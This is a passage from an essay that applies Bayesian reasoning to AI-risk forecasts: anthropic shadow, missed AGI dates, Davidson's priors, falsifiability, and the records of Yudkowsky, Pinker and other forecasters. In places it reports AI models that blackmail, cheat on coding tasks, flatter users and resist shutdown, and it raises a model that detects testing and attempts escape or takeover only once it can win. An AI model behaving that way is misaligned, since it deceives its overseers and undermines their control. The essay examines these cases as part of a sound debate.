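If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as large, and that ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They therefore concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. On this view the 8 to 1 disappears, because anyone alive to do the calculation was bound to find that humanity had survived, so survival is not evidence for either figure over the other. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses the same argument to answer people who bring up failed prophecies of doom.

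The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had other evidence. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. He learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, because he chose them for having lived so long. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. The difference comes from how he chose them, since in neither case could they have reported their own fatal heart attacks.

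To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from Earth's volcanoes. Jill sees through a telescope that Earth's people have survived. She could have seen a dead planet, so she can plainly take their survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything that she knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact has anything to do with volcanoes, so Jack should draw the same conclusion.

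The 5.5 figure shows that if the true chance is 1/2, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods. It doesn't follow that survivors who find eruptions in 1/11 of past periods should believe the true chance is 1/2. For example, suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods and compares a true chance of 1/2 with a true chance of 1/11. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

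| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues were right about the effect in the second row, which suggests a true rate higher than the observed one. But it is small compared with the effect in the first row, and the historical frequency is a good guide to the true rate. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that using the historical frequency is probably all right.

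Thomas's reply is convincing, but it assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Some philosophers reject this assumption. Some theories instead begin with a person who doesn't yet know who she is, and these can give different answers. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about a coin toss had to wait until philosophers settled that question.

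If he is right, the 8 to 1 figure stands, and humanity's long survival is strong evidence about natural dangers. Thomas reports that if our species is 200,000 years old, its survival favours an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Asteroids and volcanoes threatened people throughout that time, but superintelligent AI did not yet exist. Even Ćirković and colleagues, who list AI among the risks that people create, say that the distant past generally provides little evidence about such risks, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

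## How much a missed prediction should change belief

A warning about AI may contain a date for AGI, an argument that AI would be hard to control, and a conditional prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it. A missed date should lower belief in the date a great deal, in the argument somewhat, and in the conditional prediction very little. The size of each change can be calculated with Bayes' rule if the relevant probabilities are supplied. The worked examples below use invented people and figures.

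### The date

At the start of 2025, Ines and Karl each think it 90% likely that AGI will eventually arrive and 10% likely that it never will. Ines spreads her 90% evenly over the years 2025 to 2044, which gives each year 4.5%. Karl puts 80% on the years before 2028 and 10% on later years.

Suppose 2028 begins without AGI. Ines has used up three years of her spread, so 76.5% of her original probability is still on a future arrival and 10% on never. Her new probability that AGI will ever arrive is

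$$\frac{0.765}{0.765 + 0.10} \approx 88\%.$$

Karl has 10% left for a later arrival and 10% for never, so his probability of AGI drops to 50%. He and Ines both started at 90% and saw the same outcome, but he loses 40 percentage points and she loses only two. If a forecaster said "AGI by 2028" without giving a probability, we can't tell whether her beliefs were closer to Karl's or Ines's.

As Ines waits, she should think it less and less likely that AGI will ever come, but more and more likely that it will come in the next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this pattern, which also applies to waiting for a bus that may not be running.

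| If AGI has not arrived by the start of | Chance that it ever arrives | Chance in the next ten years | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 90% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 2028 | 88% | 52% | 5.2% |
| 2035 | 82% | 82% | 8.2% |
| 2040 | 69% | 69% | 14% |
| 2044 | 31% | 31% | 31% |

*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online post from 2011, discusses when the continued absence of AI should start to lower an estimate for the next ten years. For Ines, this starts in 2035. Her estimate rises until then, because the next ten years always contain ten full years of her spread, and each year she rules out makes the remaining years more likely.

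A missed date can therefore raise the estimate of short-term risk. If Ines thinks AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrives, then between 2025 and 2028 her estimate of the eventual risk falls from 18% to 17.7%, but her estimate of the risk over the next ten years rises from 9% to 10.4%.

This assumes that in three years Ines learns only that AGI has not arrived. In practice she would also see how fast AI was improving, and that could easily matter more than a two-point drop. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were running behind its *AI 2027* scenario, but its forecasters moved their own dates earlier because AI could handle longer tasks than they had expected.

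### Starting from the number of failed years

Ines chose her spread arbitrarily. Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2) rule is a way to get a forecast from the failures themselves. Laplace introduced it with the question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success *p*, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After *n* failures, the average value of *p* is

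$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual starting date for AI research, as one failed attempt. By the end of 2020 there had been 64. The rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021, and the chance that it has still not arrived by the end of 2036 is

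$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 80\%,$$

which leaves 20% for AGI by then.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. In 1956, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. It falls to 83% with two-year attempts and rises to 99% with one-month attempts.

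So Davidson replaced the 50% with a smaller starting figure. If the chance in the first year is 1/*m*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{m + n/v}.$$

The number *v* measures how firmly someone holds the starting estimate. Davidson calls it the number of "virtual successes", as if the person had already seen that many successes before the real attempts began. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the starting estimate is 1/100 and 100 attempts fail. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2 and *v* is 1.

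| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance for 2021, after 64 failures (*v* = 1) | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure reduce the estimated yearly chance of AGI 33-fold for someone who began at 1/2, but by less than a fifth for someone who began at 1/300. The first person's estimate fell much further because, like Karl, they had been very confident of an early success. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence of a low chance by 2036. In his framework, someone can put that chance much below 5% only if they expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

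His preferred starting figure is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based it on comparisons he calls fairly weak, such as with 11 ambitious goals in science and technology that took a median of 75 years to reach. Measuring attempts by years gives a figure of 4% for 2036. Measuring them by growth in the number of researchers raises it to 8%, and by growth in computing power to 15%, because both were growing fast. After combining the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, though plausible choices give anything from 1% to 18%.

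In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much people were spending on AI research and that AGI had not arrived. The method is reasonable for that person, so a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* was too harsh in calling it useless and objecting that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. But the method leaves out how capable AI has become, which Davidson lists as a weakness and which a reader in 2026 knows a great deal about. It is more useful for showing how little the years without AGI should change belief than for predicting a date.

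### The reasoning behind the date

A missed date can also be a reason to doubt the judgement of the people who gave it. Suppose Maya can't assess whether advanced AI would resist being switched off, and relies on a group of researchers who say that it would. She thinks there is a 50% chance that their way of thinking about AI is reliable. She gives their premise a 60% probability if their thinking is reliable and 20% if it isn't, so her overall probability is 40%.

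The group's capability forecasts then miss. Maya thinks misses like these had a probability of 0.4 if the method is reliable, since even good reasoners find the future hard to predict, and 0.8 if it is not. Her trust in the method should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and her belief in the premise to

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.6 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.2 \approx 33\%.$$

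A second, independent set of misses would lower Maya's estimate to 28%. But no number of misses could take it below 20%, the figure she would give if she ignored the group completely, because discrediting the group only removes its influence on her estimate.

If the forecasts had come true, her belief in the premise would have risen from 40% to 50%. Anyone who thinks misses discredit a group must also give it some credit for hits. The direction of a miss matters too. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic showed several worried forecasters that they had expected too little progress, which is a reason to trust their models less but not to expect weaker AI.

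Maya's calculation assumes that one method produced both the dates and the premise. That is sometimes roughly true, as when a person guesses at both, but often it isn't. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong, but his argument that such a machine could design a better one didn't use them. If the date came from a trend in computing power and the premise came from an analysis of what agents need to achieve their goals, a mistake about the trend has hardly any bearing on the premise.

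A failed prediction about how AI *behaves* is more serious than a missed date, because it is evidence about the premise as well as about the people who hold it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by the start-up Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that AI with today's skill in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. If Maya thinks today's mostly friendly behaviour had a probability of 0.3 if the premise is true and 0.6 if it is false, this evidence alone lowers her belief in the premise from 40% to 25%. MIRI's researchers would say that the two probabilities are nearly equal, because companies train their models to be friendly, and in that case her belief should hardly change. The important disagreement is therefore over the ratio of these probabilities, which a list of missed dates does not help to settle.

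### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Until somebody builds it, humanity's survival is no evidence for or against that claim. Similarly, if a bottle has a handwritten warning that its contents will kill anyone who drinks them, ten years in which nobody drinks any are no evidence about whether the warning is right.

The claim would be refuted if somebody built superintelligence with present methods and people survived. If the claim is true, though, nobody will be left to see it confirmed. It can therefore be shown false but never true, which is what Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, asked of a scientific theory. Meeting that standard is of little practical help, because running the test could kill everyone.

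Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory that makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems and passes those tests. They say a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

How much we can learn from testing weaker systems depends partly on how AI develops. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to resist people, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill them. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. They point to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world either. They argue that if AI passes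 through this range gradually, people will notice problems and correct them, as they have done with cars, planes and language models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual development doesn't remove the danger, comparing AI to enslaved dragons that can grow up slowly and still agree to kill their masters once they are grown.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the dragon story isn't evidence about AI, but it shows a weakness in their reply. Gradual progress gives people more chances to test AI systems, but a system that behaves well when it can't win may not behave well when it can. A commenter in the discussion of *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* similarly argues that today's best models can probably detect when people are testing them, and may not attempt an escape or a takeover unless they predict it could succeed.

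Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a friendly-seeming AI of hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Without specific evidence, that is implausible. The argument works for colleagues because we know from long experience that very few of them are poisoners, but nobody has similar experience of minds made by training. Companies also train a model repeatedly until it seems friendly, so it will seem friendly whatever its motives are. Its friendliness is therefore weak evidence about those motives, with a likelihood ratio close to one. That doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares either, because they still have to show that most of the motives training might produce would be deadly.

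Better evidence comes from situations that training did not cover. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day in such situations and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

### Are the dates moved so that the claim can't fail?

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticized fears of AI as unfalsifiable. He asked people who hold them what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". He thought they had little answer beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!" The writer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint in an earlier talk, summarized in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", interesting to think about but inaccessible to experiment.

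Cegłowski's complaint is less fair now than when he made it, because researchers can test whether a model cheats or interferes with a shutdown, as Palisade and METR have done. Andreessen's questions are good, but they also apply to his own essay. He predicted that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, but gave no date. He also wrote that AI doesn't have goals because it isn't alive. It is hard to say what evidence against this he would accept if a program that works around obstacles to finish a task doesn't count.

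A prediction tests a theory only against rivals that predict something different. If two people expect AI to become powerful, but one thinks it will kill us and the other thinks it will serve us, a result they both expect equally doesn't change the odds between their views. Over the past decade, people who warned about AI made many testable predictions that distinguished their view from the view that AI would stay weak. They made far fewer that distinguished it from the view that AI will be powerful but harmless. Optimists have also made few predictions that distinguish their view from the pessimists', so if early evidence can't refute the pessimists, it can't refute the optimists either. An untestable claim may still be true, but nobody should be very confident of it without some other good reason.

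Honest forecasters often have to move their dates when one passes, although critics hold this against them. At the start of 2025, Ines thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by early 2036. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, that date becomes the middle of 2037, even though her assumptions haven't changed. With Davidson's method, the date moves even faster. Someone who started with a 1/300 annual chance in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255. After 64 years without AGI, that date should be 2383, two years later for every year of waiting.

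Moving a date is suspicious if the forecaster had claimed near-certainty, denies that the miss counts against them, or only ever moves dates later. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Their August 2026 model also made predictions that could fail. By November, METR had reported a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under the model's most aggressive version.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists seldom abandon a theory because of one failed prediction, and often shouldn't. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and change the auxiliary assumptions around them. He called a research programme *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only explain failures after the event.

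When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting of it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Anyone judging the two proposals beforehand would have found them equally reasonable.

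By this standard, the forecasts of AI progress do fairly well. Forecasters have replaced vague dates with measurements such as time horizons, and their revisions produce new figures that others can check within a year or two. The claim that superintelligence would be lethal does less well. Its supporters predicted that AI would game its goals and resist shutdown, and it has done both, though there are other explanations for each. But they also expected AI to find human language and values harder to grasp than it did, and explained afterwards why its success didn't matter much. That explanation may be right, since some of them had said in advance that understanding values would not be enough. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a struggling research programme as long as they were honest about its record.

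Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it "would most naturally predict" AIs caught plotting to kill everyone. If it does predict that, the theory is testable and has so far failed a test. The two complaints are consistent only if they mean that the theory's defenders switch to a vaguer version when the natural one fails. That criticism is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares count models that blackmail, cheat on programming tasks or flatter their users as signs of "alien drives". If such cases raise the probability of their theory, a long period without any would have to lower it. They could dismiss that good behaviour as evidence only if they showed that even an unfriendly AI would nearly always behave well. Barnett and colleagues say that all this misbehaviour is distinctively human, and so supports a theory of "human drives",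 but a theory that counts blackmail, fraud and Hitler worship as human will also be difficult to refute.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi argued in November 2025 that the long absence of an intelligence explosion "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" of near-term catastrophe. He wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" in the sixty years since Good described one. He also argued that experiments in self-improvement had given modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had originated every major design advance from 2023 to 2025.

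Sixty years without an intelligence explosion should lower belief in Good's argument, but by much less than the length of time suggests. Good's explosion begins when a machine can design better machines. For most of those years no machine could do anything of the kind, so the absence of an explosion then is not evidence against his argument. Only the last few years, in which AI has been able to help with AI research, are any sort of test.

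El Louadi also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He accepts that his data do not rule out a later acceleration. A year after he wrote, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This is the kind of acceleration he had said was missing, though it was not an explosion and AI may have caused only part of it.

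### What would change their minds

Missed dates settle so little partly because most of the disagreement isn't about when things will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. On average, 40% of the basic disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The forecasts included questions such as whether AI will improve gradually, so disagreements over dates must make up less than 26%. The percentages are rough, because the arguments all come from guests of one podcast and the same few people's arguments appear in many pairs.

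One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agreed about the current state of AI and agreed that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one. Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can gradually narrow disagreements over forecasts, but that disagreements over causes need research and tests designed to distinguish between the two views.

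Several people on each side have named observations that should count against them, or have made arguments that imply some.

| Who | What would count against their view | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard, a sceptic | AGI arrives | October 2032 |
| El Louadi | AI keeps improving itself without human direction, or replicable evidence appears of the failures that people fear | no date |
| Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project | METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 2030 |
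| Barnett and colleagues (implied) | AI shows inhuman motives in ordinary use, or jumps suddenly from harmless to overwhelming | no date |
| The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who asked about crying wolf | no AI exists that could take power from humanity | 2035 at the latest |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (implied) | somebody builds superintelligence with present methods and people survive | no date |

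The first row is from Bouchard (2025), who wrote in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. This prediction is admirably clear, but one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose "essentially no chance" means 1%, and another forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by the same date. The absence of AGI by October 2032 would favour Bouchard by about 2 to 1, while its arrival by then would favour the other forecaster by 50 to 1.

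## The records of individual forecasters

If AGI arrives before October 2032, Bouchard will have made a very bad forecast. How much that should matter to anyone else depends on how far they relied on his judgement. Someone who can check a mathematical proof line by line needn't care how many mistakes its author has made before, while someone who can't follow it has little else to go on. The argument for existential risk from AI falls somewhere between. Most readers can follow the steps, but few can tell whether a step deserves a probability of 40% or 90%, so they borrow numbers from people who have spent longer on the subject. The more they borrow, the more those people's records matter. (As Maya's case showed, though, a bad record only cancels a person's influence. It isn't evidence for the opposite view.)

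### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and some readers were frightened mainly because he was. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, urged them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high.

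Garfinkel's oldest example is about nanotechnology. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default. He wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first set out to build AGI itself. The belief resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI, and its date was wrong. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, though Garfinkel argues that 20 isn't all that young and that Yudkowsky had already thought a lot about the subject. But Yudkowsky believed that Drexler, the leading expert, was giving a date of around 2013. His own guess was only three years earlier, so the mistake doesn't show that his judgement was much worse than the expert's.

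The next example is harder to excuse because the forecast was about AI, had a date, and concerned work Yudkowsky knew better than anyone. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute had started work on a programming language for this, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 he still thought that a few brilliant people might be enough.

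The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with some deep insights writes a program clever enough to rewrite itself, setting off an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and the amount of knowledge a system would need. AI has since improved by using enormous quantities of computing power and data, which favours Hanson's view. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky thought economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the passage quoted in a footnote, Yudkowsky allows that speed only for the last stage, after "some number of years" of slower progress.

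Yudkowsky was wrong to expect the decisive advance to come from a small project in a basement. The debate was also about whether AI that improves AI would set off an intelligence explosion, and that question is still open. The acceleration METR reported in 2026 happened inside one of the best-funded companies in the world, so even if it leads to an explosion, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about how it would happen.

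Garfinkel adds two cases in which he thinks Yudkowsky treated a weak argument as a strong one. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when his case still relied on a very sudden take-off. He later gave prominence to "coherence arguments", which are attempts to infer how advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice. Garfinkel concedes that these examples are evidence of bad judgement only for readers who already think the arguments were weak. Readers who can assess the arguments well enough to reach that view have little need to consult Yudkowsky's record.

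Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the misses into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel remembered him explaining why he took so long to see the danger of AI and saying little about overconfidence.

### Do qualitative predictions count?

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought choosing examples this way was fair for someone who is already highly respected and often mentions his own successes. The examples are enough to show that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, which is all Garfinkel claimed, but like the lists of missed AGI dates, they can't show how often a forecaster is wrong.

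The safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without such a list of errors had never made any big claims. He also thought the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade was much better evidence than anything in the post. That is doubtful, because Yudkowsky had persuaded many of those people, directly or through others, so their agreement isn't independent of his judgement.

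A better example for Yudkowsky's defenders to cite is his numerical forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In discussions with Paul Christiano in 2021 and 2022, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky had also thought this unlikely, but the result favours his view of AI progress over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1.

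Most of the predictions people admire Yudkowsky for were not numerical. He said early on that AI would matter enormously and that controlling it would be hard. Ngo thought this was the relevant kind of success, because he saw deferring to someone as mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether everyone's chance of dying soon was 5% or 99%.

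Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave an example of why the number matters. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Humanity's chance of surviving AI is one in 10,000 if the risk is 99.99%, Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's figure, and one in two if the risk is 50%. A foundation dividing its money between the two dangers would value pandemic work 5,000 times as highly on the second estimate.

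Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He proposed correcting for it and then giving the corrected view a good deal of weight. For example, suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim that every other researcher thinks 10% likely. Halving his figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 \approx 0.21,$$

about twice what the others believe. The correction does most of the work here, and choosing its size requires knowing how often the things Yudkowsky calls 90% likely happen.

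Qualitative predictions can count in a forecaster's favor if they were made in advance, when other people expected something different, and proved correct. The prediction that AI would be very important met this standard, but the prediction that progress would come more from insight than from computing power did not. A good record of this kind is a reason to read someone's arguments closely. It doesn't support a probability of 99% over one of 50%, because forecasters who held either view would have made much the same qualitative predictions.

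### Pinker and the language models

Sceptics have records too. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, on the ground that such debates reward zingers and dominance, and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. His case, part of which dates from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, comes down to four arguments:

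- Intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience.
- Being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. Evolution gave people that desire, and nothing about intelligence requires a machine to have it.
- The story of an AI that turns everyone into paperclips assumes a fanatical pursuit of one goal. It also assumes a machine brilliant enough to conquer the world and too stupid to understand what its makers meant.
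- Engineers make dangerous technology safe by testing it and adding safeguards, with independent oversight and human control. Stories of doom don't help them.

Pinker also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.

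Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's predictions. He said that at each stage, starting around GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker had found it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson describes the 2022 exchange similarly, saying that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own by its abilities.

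An opponent chose these examples, and none includes a probability or a deadline. But they are all wrong in the same direction, and Pinker has conceded the main point. METR's time horizons, whatever their merits as a measure, have grown exponentially since 2023.

These misses bear mainly on his first argument. If intelligence were as fragmented as Pinker suggests, bigger models should have improved at some things and stayed poor at others. Instead, as Alexander points out, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets, and one study found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in their scores on any given benchmark. Alexander concludes that progress will eventually level off, but that nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. Pinker can still argue that higher scores don't replace slow experiments in the physical world.

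Pinker's other arguments don't depend on how fast AI improves, so his forecasting record is little help in judging them. Omohundro's chess robot answers his argument about dominance, since it resists being switched off even though it has no goal of ruling anyone. His argument about paperclips looks stronger than it did in 2018, because language models usually do understand what people mean. Readers who can weigh these points themselves don't need to consider his forecasts about GPT-3.

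In November, Pinker applied the same method to Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for very powerful AI to arrive, which does not imply that arrival that year was probable, and their median dates were later.

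Pinker has a stronger point about Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) highlights in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary. Carlsmith said nearly the same of his own estimate. But Pinker's word "preposterous" also expresses a very low probability, and he has no better record than Alexander to support it. In his September letter, Pinker suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. Such bets would give both men clearer records, though any that could be settled soon would test their views of AI progress more than their views of extinction.

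### A critic who changed his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruism from better causes. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (2026), he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He thinks he went wrong by trusting mainstream institutions to notice if something transformative was coming, and by treating any argument that needed several leaps of imagination as frivolous. Steven Pinker made a similar criticism of such arguments in 2023, when he accused people who fear AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

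The forecasts that impressed Matthews include those that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about 2025. He calls them very accurate, except that they underestimated revenue. He was also impressed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the actual pace at $650 billion to $700 billion.

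All of these successes were in predicting how capable AI would become or how much money it would attract. Matthews also says the early believers shared an openness to the idea that AI might be a huge deal, more than any particular forecast. He now tries to engage with their wilder claims instead of dismissing them, though he still doubts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year. This is a sensible response to their record, and it stops well short of accepting their estimates of extinction risk. His 2015 article also attacked multiplying a tiny, invented reduction in risk by an astronomical number of future people. Better AI weakens that objection only by making it harder to claim that the risk is tiny.

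### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Arguments about one person's record suffer from small, hand-picked samples. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, with prizes for well-argued written reasons (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

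The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table gives extinction figures from Longterm Wiki, followed by AI arrival forecasts from Hadshar. The organisers needed someone to judge whether AGI existed, so they asked forecasters whether Nick Bostrom would say that it did.

| Question | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
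|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

(Only five AI experts answered the questions about Bostrom, and about 30 superforecasters did.)

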